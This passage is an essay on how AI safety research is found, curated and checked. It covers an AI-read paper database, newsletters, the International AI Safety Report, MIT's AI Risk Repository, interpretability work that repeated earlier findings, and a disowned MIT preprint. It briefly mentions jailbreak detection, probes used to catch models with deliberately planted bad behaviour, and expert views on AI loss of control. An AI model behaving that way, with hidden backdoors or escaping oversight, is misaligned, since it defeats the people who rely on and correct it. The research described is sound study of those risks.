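In 2026 a newcomer to the field with the username Corm tried delegating almost all of the reading to Anthropic's model Claude. Corm's *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (2026) describes the resulting database of nearly 4,000 papers, each with a summary and tags by Claude. Corm first asked Claude to find as many safety papers and existing lists of papers as it could, which produced about 350 papers. Corm then collected every paper that cited at least three of those, about 8,000 in all. Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classified as AI safety. Rounding and later additions probably explain why the database total is higher.

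The database serves a different purpose from the newsletter or the Shallow Review. A researcher can search it for every paper that uses a certain technique, or have an AI agent read the short descriptions and pick out the papers worth opening for a particular problem. Corm used it to find datasets for another project, many of them in little-known papers that ordinary searches miss.

Requiring three citations favours authors who already know the safety literature. Suppose core safety papers cite an average of five of the 350 starting papers, and papers from a neighbouring field, such as computer security or law, cite an average of two. If the counts vary at random around those averages (a Poisson distribution), the rule drops about one in eight of the core papers but two-thirds of the neighbouring papers. Claude then drops more of the neighbouring work, because it is less likely to classify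 a paper on the edge of the subject with confidence. About 5,000 papers failed at that stage, and Corm doesn't report checking a sample of them.

Corm acknowledges that the database also tends to lack blog posts and anything else without an arXiv version. Readers soon found that it was missing two papers from Transformer Circuits, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, and contained nothing from Distill, an online machine-learning journal. Someone who relied on it could easily repeat older interpretability work without knowing. Other readers asked for posts from LessWrong, and Corm began working on a way to include them.

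Corm concluded that many of the papers, probably most, are not substantive and exist mainly to advance academic careers. That may be right, but the database can't establish it. Claude scored each paper for novelty and applicability, and Corm advises against giving those scores much weight. Corm had also been learning about the field for only about a month.

The count of safety papers at the large conferences used titles and abstracts rather than citations, so it could include a paper whose authors had never read the usual safety literature. A more complete database could combine this method with a citation search, since a paper that the citation search misses may still have a clear abstract.

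### Curators active now

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes Import AI, a newsletter about AI policy and AI research in general that was still appearing in 2026. In *Import AI 421*, for example, Clark discusses a paper on the technical tools governments would need to slow or stop AI development. Clark's position may affect the newsletter's coverage of Anthropic and its competitors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was publishing long commentaries on new models and AI policy in November 2026. Mowshowitz is one of the four curators whose links the Shallow Review used in 2025, along with Gasteiger, Paleka and Lenz.

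Other services have stopped or publish irregularly. *Newsletters*, a page kept by Multicore and Shah, lists several of them, including Quintin Pope's roundups of alignment papers and the ML Safety Newsletter, which Dan Hendrycks helped to write after contributing to Shah's newsletter. It helps to check the date of the latest issue before relying on any of these.

Following several curators adds less coverage than it seems to, because curators find papers through one another. Shah used other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and a recommendation site called Arxiv Sanity. Larks used Shah's newsletter, along with organisations' websites, citations and direct requests to researchers. Corm started partly from existing lists. If two curators each find 60% of the relevant papers, a reader who follows both will miss 16% if they search independently, but 40% if one only copies the other. Readers therefore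 do better to pair curators who search in different places, such as one who follows arXiv and one who follows forums or government documents.

Curators depend on their tools too. By 2019 Arxiv Sanity, Shah's main source of academic papers, had almost stopped producing useful results, and Twitter was showing Shah more controversy and less research. Shah didn't know why and asked readers for alternatives. Subscribers could not have noticed the change from the newsletter alone.

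### When a curator stops

In 2019, one regular reader told Shah that they didn't know how they would find all the new work without the newsletter. After it stopped, other people started similar services, including ML Safety Updates, which launched in October 2022, three months after Shah's last issue. But a new curator has different interests and priorities, so readers who switch may lose coverage of a topic without noticing.

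Some readers rely on popularity instead. *Hiatus EA and LW post summaries* announced a four-to-six-month break in a service that summarised EA Forum and LessWrong posts. It suggested several substitutes, including a digest that favoured posts with many votes or active discussion and an audio library of posts that had passed a vote threshold. Both are easy to keep running because nobody has to read everything, but they bring back the problem that posts noticed early attract more attention.

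Shah's spreadsheet archive can still help a researcher find and understand work from 2018 to 2022, but its opinions don't reflect later failures or corrections.

Readers can prepare for a curator's departure by noting which sources the curator uses, since most of them will remain. Curators can make themselves easier to replace by publishing their sources, criteria and rejected candidates. The Shallow Review's code and candidate links are public, so another team could repeat its search if the current team stopped, though it would still need people willing to read the results.

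## How the International AI Safety Report selects evidence

Shah and Larks each covered the field largely alone, and stopped when they had less time. Governments have set up a much larger project, the *International AI Safety Report*, for officials, legislators and advisers, who need the conclusions of AI safety research but mostly won't read the papers. It summarises research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task. The 2026 edition has 220 pages and 1,451 references, so most readers can't check more than a few of its sources.

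### Who writes and reviews it

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, countries agreed to support the report. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the report's secretariat with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The UK's technology department (DSIT, 2025) promised to provide a secretariat until the report has a long-term international home.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and has final responsibility for it. More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Outside specialists commented on early drafts, and a full draft then went to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and a panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses. Panel members could give only technical feedback, and the writers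 decided what to accept.

The UK government states that neither industry nor governments influenced the content of the 2025 edition. Readers have to take this largely on trust, because a list of reviewers doesn't show what each of them asked to change. The 2025 panel had nominees from 30 countries, including one from the US Department of Commerce. The 2026 edition names 29 countries, but not the United States, where most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters.

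### How the writers choose evidence and record disagreement

Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, the first full edition, lists six signs of a high-quality source:

- It makes an original contribution.
- It engages thoroughly with earlier research.
- It discusses objections in good faith.
- It describes its methods clearly and examines them critically.
- It states its limitations.
- It has influenced other scientists.

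Peer review is not on the list, because the field moves too fast for the writers to wait for it. The list also sets no threshold for how well a paper must do, so two careful people could easily disagree about whether a preprint meets Bengio's standard. McMaster's appraisers, who apply written criteria to each kind of medical study, usually reach the same verdict. The last sign favours older and more popular work, since a month-old paper has had little time to influence anyone.

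The International AI Safety Report describes expert disagreement in words. The 2025 edition gives three views on whether loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, will happen in the next several years. Some experts find it implausible, some find it likely, and some think it has a modest probability but would be severe enough to deserve attention. A policy reader can see from this that there is no consensus, but not how many experts hold each view. The 2026 edition adds forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios, which range from stagnation to faster progress by 2030.

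Contributors don't have to agree with everything in the report. For example, Geoffrey Hinton is one of the senior advisers, but an official can't present a sentence from the report as his opinion.

### A timetable built around summits

| Publication | Date | Occasion or subject |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | Seoul summit |
| First full edition | 29 January 2025 | Paris summit |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | Capabilities and what they mean for risks |
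| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | Safeguards and risk management |
| Second full edition | 3 February 2026 | India summit |

The first full edition, published in 2025, drew on evidence published before 5 December 2024, about eight weeks before its release. For the 2026 edition, the cut-off was the start of December 2025, about nine weeks before publication. These gaps are short compared with those for medical reviews, which can take up to a year from the last search to publication. But people use each edition until the next one appears, and when the 2026 edition came out, the newest evidence in the 2025 edition was 14 months old.

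Even eight weeks was too long in the winter of 2024, because OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, after the writers had finished. The results included a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including Bengio, had thought out of reach. In a note at the front, Bengio asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written. The assessments stayed the same, apart from footnotes pointing to the note. A reader who went straight to one chapter could easily have missed the note.

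The Key Updates are short reports on selected subjects. In the foreword to the first (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*), Bengio explained that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) added in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that people soon treat new abilities as normal, which makes it hard to judge how fast AI is improving. They noted that the best models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25% since the start of the year.

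*International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered safeguards in its second update. *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (PR Newswire, 2025) gives the same reason for publishing it. But an update revises only the subjects it covers, so the rest of the previous edition becomes more out of date.

### How long one claim stayed accurate

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists things that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not do, including solving mathematics and science problems that require novel insight. By July 2026, less than six months after the report's publication, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had contradicted that claim by disproving the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, in three or more dimensions. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), the 21 July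 issue of the AI Safety Newsletter, included the solution of a longstanding open mathematics problem among its main items.

The claim was reasonable at the report's evidence cutoff, when the best-known results were gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a school competition whose problems already have solutions. The International AI Safety Report also warned in the same edition that progress might speed up dramatically before 2030, and that warning has held up much better than the list. One result can overturn a claim that AI cannot do something, so officials should look for newer evidence before repeating such a claim. A newsletter is more useful for this than an annual report.

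### MIT's AI Risk Repository

Researchers at MIT and elsewhere took a different approach. Instead of asking experts to agree on a text, they collected existing lists and classifications of AI risks and put every risk into one database. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, describe how they did it:

1. On 4 April 2024 they searched the citation database Scopus and seven preprint servers for English-language documents that combined terms for AI, for risk or harm, and for a framework, taxonomy or review.
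2. Two people screened titles and abstracts with ASReview, the tool that shows likely relevant papers first.
3. They followed references and citations, and asked experts what was missing.
4. They copied each risk from the chosen documents as closely as possible to the authors' wording.
5. They sorted the risks by cause and by type of harm, adapting two existing classifications until the risks fitted.

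The team screened 7,945 of 17,288 records and left the rest unread. One of their conditions for stopping was that four papers they already knew to be important had appeared. Three appeared, but ASReview had ranked the fourth several thousand places further down, which the team blamed on a bug. They switched to a different statistical model, and both screeners found the paper within the first two records. They noticed the problem only because they already knew about that paper, so an unfamiliar paper ranked equally low could have gone unread.

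The first version drew on 43 documents, of which 21 came from the database search, 13 from references and citations, and 9 from experts. The search alone would have missed more than half of them.

ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reports more than 700 risks in the first version. The database now has 1,725, from 74 documents, but its classification by harm has grown only from 23 subdomains to 24. Most of the new entries therefore add examples of familiar kinds of risk or restate the same risks in other words.

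Updates to the MIT AI Risk Repository have come more slowly than planned. The team intended to publish one every quarter in 2025 (*Repository Updates*, 2024). Slattery and colleagues count nine documents added between March and December 2025. *Repository Update* (2025) announced the same number for Version 4 that December, so it seems that nothing was added for about nine months. The team now describes a twice-yearly cycle.

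The database contains no estimates of how likely or severe each risk is. One person usually classified each risk, and nobody has tested whether outsiders would classify the risks the same way. The counts show only how often documents mention a risk. More than 75% of the documents mention safety failures of AI systems, while 3% mention AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems could be harmed. A risk may have a low count because it is new, neglected or unimportant, and readers can't tell which from the database.

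### Blind spots and company evidence

A large panel can still overlook something if all its members tend to overlook it. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) objects that the 2025 edition deals mainly with technical ways to reduce risk, and that a reliable system is not necessarily safe. For example, a medical AI tool might work exactly as designed and still cause harm in a hospital that has no staff to check its advice.

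The 2025 edition was explicitly limited to mostly technical matters. The 2026 edition added a section on building societal resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb and recover from harm. But it also narrowed the scope to risks from the most advanced AI and dropped the chapters on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new United Nations panel. Their removal is therefore not evidence that these problems have become less serious.

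Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, so the panel is not a fully independent check on the report. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned in July 2026 that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act. The International AI Safety Report makes almost the same argument and calls it the "evidence dilemma". *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites both reports in one footnote. A reader who counts them as separate confirmations makes the mistake that intelligence analysts call creeping validity.

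The choice of contributors makes the report less likely to be one-sided on at least one major dispute. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are sceptical of predictions that superintelligence will soon remake society, contributed to the 2026 edition, as did Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned of catastrophe.

Company reports and preprints are hard to grade because the company often controls the model, the test and the decision to publish. The report mainly handles this by labelling and discussing such evidence instead of excluding it. Asterisks mark many citations of company work, including the developers' own accounts of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first Key Update also gives reasons to doubt some of the scores it includes. It reports that the best models solved over 60% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, but also cites an analysis that found up to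 35% word-for-word overlap with the test's problems, a sign that models had memorised some of them.

That helps readers discount exaggerated results but protects them less from false ones. A preprint can be influential and describe its methods clearly but still be wrong, as policy readers learned when a university disowned a widely cited AI study. The Risk Repository doesn't grade its sources. Of its 74 documents, 41 are preprints or reports, and the risks they describe count the same as those from peer-reviewed articles.

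### Have officials used either one?

Officials have circulated the International AI Safety Report. On 29 January 2025 Peter Kyle (2025), then the UK's technology secretary, sent a copy to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee. Australia's industry department has a page on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that names the country's representative on the panel. Ministers from the UK, France and India have written forewords.

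These are weak signs of influence, because the governments involved helped create the report and had good reason to promote it. DSIT and PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) each announced that the findings would inform a summit that had not yet taken place. Kyle's letter also mentions a government plan for AI-driven growth, but that plan was published earlier that month, before the report.

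There is even less evidence for the Risk Repository. The Paris Peace Forum's *MIT AI Risk Repository* (2025) lists it as a project for the Paris summit, and MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* includes policymakers among its intended users. None of these documents records officials giving one of these products as their reason for changing a draft law, a safety threshold or a budget, which would be better evidence. However, officials may learn from a report without citing it, or cite it to support a decision they have already made.

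### When to open the original

A policy researcher can rely on the International AI Safety Report to learn the main arguments, see which questions experts dispute and locate studies. The Risk Repository works well as a checklist. The average framework covers only 8 of the repository's 24 subdomains, so anyone who starts from a single framework will probably overlook whole categories of risk.

Researchers should open the original study before quoting a number or basing a decision on it. Figures for the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person, show why. The doubling times in this table are calculated from the published figures.

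| Publication | Start | End | Period | Success rate | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Key Update | 18 minutes | over 2 hours | a year | 50% | about 4.4 months |
| Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, same day | 40 minutes | over 2 hours | January to August 2025 | 50% | about 4.4 months |
| 2026 edition, key developments | under 10 minutes | about 30 minutes | a year | "reliably" | about 7.6 months |

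The October 2025 Key Update and the February 2026 edition give different figures because they use different success rates, and a model can complete much longer tasks if it only has to succeed half the time than if it has to succeed reliably. Someone who compared only the end points might think that AI got worse between the two. If the trends continued, AI would reach tasks that take a 40-hour week after about 19 months on the Key Update's figures, but after about four years on the 2026 edition's. An official planning for job losses or cyberattacks needs to know which success rate matters for the decision, and "reliably" doesn't specify one. The original study should give the exact threshold and describe the tasks, which were mostly in software.

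## Interpretability research that repeated earlier findings

A researcher can read every study that the safety literature cites and still miss work that another field published under different names. Critics say this has happened in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. Interpretability researchers try to match a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes as it turns input into output, with ideas that people understand.

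### The charge

Safety researchers could have missed a lot of earlier interpretability work. In *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), Räuker, Ho and colleagues reviewed more than 300 works, most of them from outside AI safety. They called the state of interpretability research "largely unproductive" because researchers often treated plausible explanations as proven and showed only their best examples. They did not accuse safety researchers of ignoring other researchers' work.

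Stephen Casper, one of the survey's four authors, made that accusation in a 2023 series of forum posts, the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence. Of the survey's 21 subsections on methods, Casper wrote, only 4 drew substantially on work by safety researchers. Only 1 dealt with their favourite subject, circuits, which are small groups of neurons that perform a task together. Casper had also often heard people in the field advise newcomers to start projects instead of reading much. This form of triage saves time at first, but a newcomer who follows it has no way to notice what they missed.

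*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) explains how the gap arose. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work that reverse-engineers a network, much as a programmer might recover source code from a finished program. Olah was studying image classifiers, which researchers usually explained by highlighting the pixels that affected a decision, so the approach was new. In 2021 Olah's group, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models. But language researchers had been studying the insides of such models since at least 2016 and had held a popular workshop on the subject since 2018.

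Mechanistic interpretability researchers and language researchers published in different places. Until mid-2023, most mechanistic work appeared on forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and some safety researchers opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI progress. Many language researchers didn't know the newer mechanistic community existed. Reading lists in popular tutorials for newcomers started with papers from 2021 or 2022, so they left out the earlier work, much as the Ariane analysts' search for "1996" left out later corrections.

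When mechanistic interpretability researchers began submitting to academic conferences, the older interpretability community complained publicly. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the 2018 workshop, said that one paper did not engage with about five years of work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Saphra and Wiegreffe had published in the older tradition, so some of the neglected work was their own, but they credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular.

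### Overlapping features

Three of the alleged repetitions are specific enough to check. The first concerns neurons that are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars. Olah and colleagues described such neurons in 2017 and called them "polysemantic" in 2020. They suggested that networks store features in "superposition", with several features sharing the same neurons.

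Yoshua Bengio and colleagues discussed "entangled" representations in 2012, and a large literature on disentangling them followed. In 2016, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used the terms "polysemous" and "superposition" in their work on word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language program. They found that the vector for a word with several meanings is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors for its separate meanings.

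The basic idea was therefore four to eight years old in 2020. Olah's group added to it by tracing overlapping features through the circuits of an image classifier, and in 2022 some of the same researchers built small networks to test when features start to overlap. According to Casper, the group seems to have known about the disentanglement literature in 2020 but mentioned it without citing any of it, and the 2022 paper discussed earlier work much more thoroughly. The missing citations mattered because a newcomer who searched for "superposition" would not find papers on "entanglement".

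### Swapping activations

The second case is activation patching, a way to test what a part of a network does. Suppose a model correctly answers 4 × (1 + 6) with 28, and a researcher suspects that certain activations hold the sum in brackets. The researcher runs the model on 9 × (2 + 3) and copies those activations into the first calculation. If this is right, the model now answers 20, which is 4 × 5.

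Jesse Vig and colleagues used this kind of swap on neural networks in 2020. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed it independently, but learned of Vig's paper before publishing their own later that year and cited it extensively. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used a version of the technique to find where a language model stores facts, then edited those facts. The editing was new, and they cited Vig's paper for the underlying method. But Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that a popular guide to mechanistic interpretability by Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the field, credited the technique to Meng's paper. A newcomer who relied on the guide would have dated the technique two years too late.

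Causal scrubbing, a related method that the safety organisation Redwood Research published in 2022, tests a whole explanation by swapping every activation that the explanation treats as interchangeable. When a reader asked about its similarity to Geiger's work, the team replied that they knew that work well, considered their method importantly different and had forgotten to cite him. A missing citation is therefore poor evidence that researchers hadn't read a paper, although it still means their readers don't learn about the earlier work.

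### Sparse autoencoders

The third case is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that addresses the problem of overlapping features. It rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope each entry, called a latent, will represent a single understandable idea. Work by Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic and by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues made the method well known in 2023.

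Arora's 2016 paper had already used a sparse dictionary to separate the meanings of words. Anant Subramanian and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on word vectors in work first posted in 2017. In 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, in a paper that Cunningham and colleagues cited. The 2023 teams added a fast way to compute the entries, larger dictionaries and automatic descriptions of what each entry seemed to represent. This looks more like ordinary scientific progress than rediscovery, though many people who joined the field afterwards probably thought it began in 2023.

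Other items on Casper's list are weaker. Casper compared the search for circuits to program synthesis, the automatic writing of computer programs, and suggested that safety researchers had reinvented part of that field. One commenter replied that recommending reading about program synthesis might be sensible, but that "reinventing" was far too strong a word.

### What defenders say

Mechanistic researchers replied that they had different goals and, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), argued that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight than earlier methods. This is true of some results. For example, in 2022 Anthropic researchers described induction heads, pairs of components that let a model continue a repeated pattern. Earlier work had mostly described such components one at a time, and Saphra and Wiegreffe report that the discovery excited the older community too. But a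 different goal doesn't explain why someone would skip papers that used the same method.

Defenders can also argue that old methods had to change for large models. This argument fits sparse autoencoders well, because a word vector is a single fixed list of numbers, while a large model produces new activations for every passage. Building Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders from Google DeepMind, took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. The argument fits activation patching less well, since Vig and colleagues had already tested it on GPT-2, an earlier model of the same type.

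Others see rediscovery as useful confirmation. If one group finds overlapping features in word vectors and another finds them in image classifiers, the idea probably applies widely. But somebody has to notice that the two groups found the same thing, which is harder when they use different terms. The confirmation is also weaker if the second group had already heard of the idea.

One commenter added that academics always complain about missing citations, and that almost any paper has a forerunner in hindsight. Casper agreed that citations were not the main issue. Writing as scasper, Casper said that work on superposition "has created generational confusion and insularity that are harmful". Casper also accepted that a new framing of an old idea can be productive, but saw no sign of that here. Casper's view is informed, but nobody has tested it.

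### When simple probes beat sparse autoencoders

If safety researchers lost anything by overlooking earlier work, it was probably effort they would otherwise have spent differently. The most likely example is the enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders between 2023 and 2025, when a much simpler tool, the linear probe, was already available. To build a probe, a researcher collects a model's activations on examples with and without some property, such as harmful intent, and fits a weighted sum of the activations to tell the two groups apart. The resulting detector takes little compute.

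Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared ordinary probes with probes trained on sparse autoencoder latents. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They trained five kinds of ordinary probe on activations from the language model Gemma 2 9B, and trained the sparse autoencoder probes on only the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes.

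Kantamneni and colleagues chose probes as a practitioner would have to, before seeing the test results. For each task, they picked the probe that did best on separate validation data, first from ordinary probes only and then with sparse autoencoder probes added. Trying many sparse autoencoder probes and reporting the best test score could have unfairly favoured them. With plenty of data, the added probes were chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly.

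The team then made the tasks harder by using very few examples, making one class rare, mislabelling some of the data or changing the type of text between training and testing. Understandable latents might have helped in these conditions, but on average they gave no advantage. The team had wanted sparse autoencoders to win, and in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* they recall being "initially tricked by promising results", which disappeared each time they found a strong baseline.

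In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for detecting harmful requests, a task with direct safety value. They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, including new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

| Probe | Training data | New datasets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on all activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
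| One latent | Failed to fit | Much worse |
| About 20 latents | Fitted well | Distinctly worse |
| Latents from an autoencoder retrained on chat data | Fitted well | Closed about half the gap |

Even a linear probe did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations than on the originals, so the autoencoder had apparently discarded relevant information. The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because the team had used sparse autoencoders to find formatting quirks that gave away the answers, and removing these quirks may have helped the linear probes.

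Smith and colleagues at DeepMind stopped giving priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. They still recommended the method for exploring puzzling behaviour and debugging datasets, and they planned to continue with other interpretability projects. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, described the change much more broadly, writing that DeepMind was giving lower priority to mechanistic interpretability.

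Sparse autoencoders may still be useful despite both studies' results. They might reveal something nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect. A more recent paper, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, disputes a separate negative result on controlling what a model writes.

### Would more reading have brought the test forward?

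Language researchers had already written about the need for such comparisons after making mistakes with probes. By 2019, several papers had shown that some probing methods seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from trained networks, and John Hewitt and Percy Liang had called for proper controls. In 2022, more than a year before sparse autoencoders became popular, Räuker and colleagues recommended comparing interpretability methods with random baselines and simpler methods.

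In the older literature, Räuker and colleagues also cite a proof that no method can reliably separate unlabeled features without built-in assumptions about the model and the data. The proof doesn't rule out sparse autoencoders, which assume that few features are active at once, but it was a good reason to test them on artificial data with known features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at a conference in 2026, reports such a test. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

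Reading these papers might not have changed what people did, because people can know about a simple method and still put off comparing it with the one they hope will work. Mechanistic interpretability researchers knew about linear probes. Nanda had used them in 2023, and Anthropic researchers had used them in 2024 to detect models with deliberately planted bad behaviour. Nanda was also an author of both 2025 comparisons. The field mostly judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed activations, because that is easy to measure and improve.

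The comparison on 113 tasks came about 16 months after Anthropic's 2023 paper. It used the Gemma Scope autoencoders, which were released in the summer of 2024, so a test on that scale could have come only about half a year sooner. Researchers could have run smaller tests earlier, and a few published negative results in 2024. On this evidence, wider reading might have saved some people several months of work on sparse autoencoders, or it might have changed nothing.

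### Safety and ethics researchers

AI safety is similarly separate from AI ethics, which studies current harms such as discrimination by automated systems. The two fields share some problems. For example, ethics researchers who want to explain a decision to the person it affects may need the same tools as safety researchers who want to know why a model misbehaved.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for keywords, then had a language model check the matches. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 used only safety keywords, 2,959 used only ethics keywords and 609 used both. The co-author network included the 4,564 people who wrote at least two of these papers.

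The headline result is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field. In the published figures, there were about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between safety and ethics authors, and 491 of 591 is 83.1%. This total excludes all links to the 51% of authors in the network whose papers matched both sets of keywords, so it covers collaboration among specialists, not the whole community. But one passing mention of fairness could put a safety researcher in the mixed group, so the share of people who really work in both fields is probably well below half.

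Roytburg and Miller also compared several results with what they would expect if authors had been labeled "safety" or "ethics" at random. The chance figure in the first row is calculated from the numbers above.

| Measure | Observed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists' collaborations within their own field | 83.1% | about 51% |
| Safety–ethics pairs connected through at most five links | 16.9% | 21.5% |
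| Shortest paths between the fields that run through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| The same for the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |

The first row is strong evidence that the fields are separate. The last two rows are much weaker evidence, because a few well-connected authors would hold almost any network of this shape together. Roytburg and Miller nevertheless emphasise that contact between the fields depends on a handful of people.

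Co-authorship is also an indirect measure of reading, because people read far more papers than they help to write. Roytburg and Miller chose not to use citations, which they consider a noisy sign of influence, and they say their results don't rule out an exchange of ideas. Citations would be a more useful measure of missed work, especially if someone counted how often each field cites the other's papers on shared problems. The closest figure in these sources is about a different divide, between machine learning and language research. Saphra found that more than three times as many ICML 2020 papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any of the main language conferences. Machine-learning researchers were already reading little language research when the mechanistic community formed.

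Some of the separation is deliberate. Many ethics researchers think speculation about extinction distracts from current harms, and some engineers find ethics papers too vague to act on. A researcher may be right to skip the other field for such a reason, but can also miss useful methods by doing so. Roytburg and Miller themselves write that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* largely neglects bias, though that edition had a chapter on it.

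### Testimony about late discovery

Researchers may also find missed work too late for it to be of much use. In *How do you follow AI (safety) news?*, peterhartree (September 2024) reported seeing safety professionals, including leaders in the field, learn of important facts, papers, people or organisations "months or years later than they would have wished to". This is testimony from one forum author who wanted to help and asked others how they kept up. The post includes no names, number of cases or description of the effects of the delays.

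The testimony is plausible, since the field's curators disagree about what to include and large fields concentrate attention on a few famous papers. But it may overstate how often researchers find papers late, because late discoveries are more memorable than timely ones. It may also understate the problem, because people who never found an important paper can't report missing it. peterhartree reported rarely missing a big story but probably missing several interesting items a week, and reading only about a fifth of the items saved for later.

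### How someone could measure the loss

Nobody appears to have measured how much time, money or progress AI safety has lost by overlooking earlier work. Casper and the critics whom Saphra and Wiegreffe quote chose examples that supported their complaint, Roytburg and Miller measured collaboration, and the probe comparisons tested a method. A study of the loss itself could work like this:

1. Draw 200 safety interpretability papers from 2020 to 2025 at random, including forum posts, along with 200 interpretability papers from outside safety for comparison.
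2. Remove the reference lists and give each paper to two specialists, one from each community. They search for work at least a year older that reports the same method or finding, using the terms of both fields.
3. Have a third person decide whether each match is a true repetition, an old method in a new setting or only a related idea, and then check whether the later paper cited it.
4. Ask the authors of uncited repetitions when they learned of the earlier work, how long the repeated part took and what they would have done differently.

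If 15% of the safety papers repeated uncited work, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. The comparison group matters because every field repeats some earlier work. Authors' guesses about what they would have done differently are unreliable, so an experiment would need to support the last step. A training programme could give a random half of its new teams an expert search for earlier work before they begin. About 40 teams in each half would usually be enough to detect a rise from 20% to 50% in the share that change their plans. Judges who didn't know which teams had received the search could then rate the finished projects.

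Until someone runs such a study, a researcher can estimate whether searching for precedents is worth the time for a particular project. Suppose the project will take 400 hours and the search will take 10, including emails asking a few people in neighbouring fields what they call the idea. If the search would find any existing precedent, and a precedent would make the whole project pointless, the search is worth doing when the chance that a precedent exists is above 10 in 400, or 2.5%. If the search would find only half of the precedents, and half of a repeated project would still be useful, the threshold rises to 10%.

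## A widely cited AI study that its university disowned

Overlooking earlier work wastes effort, but believing an unreliable paper can do more harm, because readers pass its claims on. In late 2024, many well-informed people believed a preprint about AI in a materials laboratory by an MIT doctoral student in economics, but MIT disowned the paper in May 2025.

### What the preprint claimed

Nobody should now rely on any of the results in the preprint *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024). It described an experiment with 1,018 scientists in 221 teams at a large, unnamed US company. An AI tool suggested recipes for new materials, and the scientists chose which ones to test. The company supposedly assigned the teams at random to three groups, which got the tool about six months apart, starting in May 2022. Comparing teams that had the tool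 with teams still waiting for it would show the tool's effect.

Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, which led to 39% more patent filings and 17% more product prototypes. The top tenth of scientists raised their output by 81%, while the bottom third gained little. In a survey, 82% of the scientists were less satisfied with their work.

The preprint claimed to be the first to measure AI's effect on real industrial research using random assignment, the strongest design for such a question. The result also mattered to AI forecasters, since some forecasts depend on how much AI speeds up science. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on problems such as AI risk, cited the preprint in arguing that human-level AI could arrive by 2030.

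### From a seminar to a central bank

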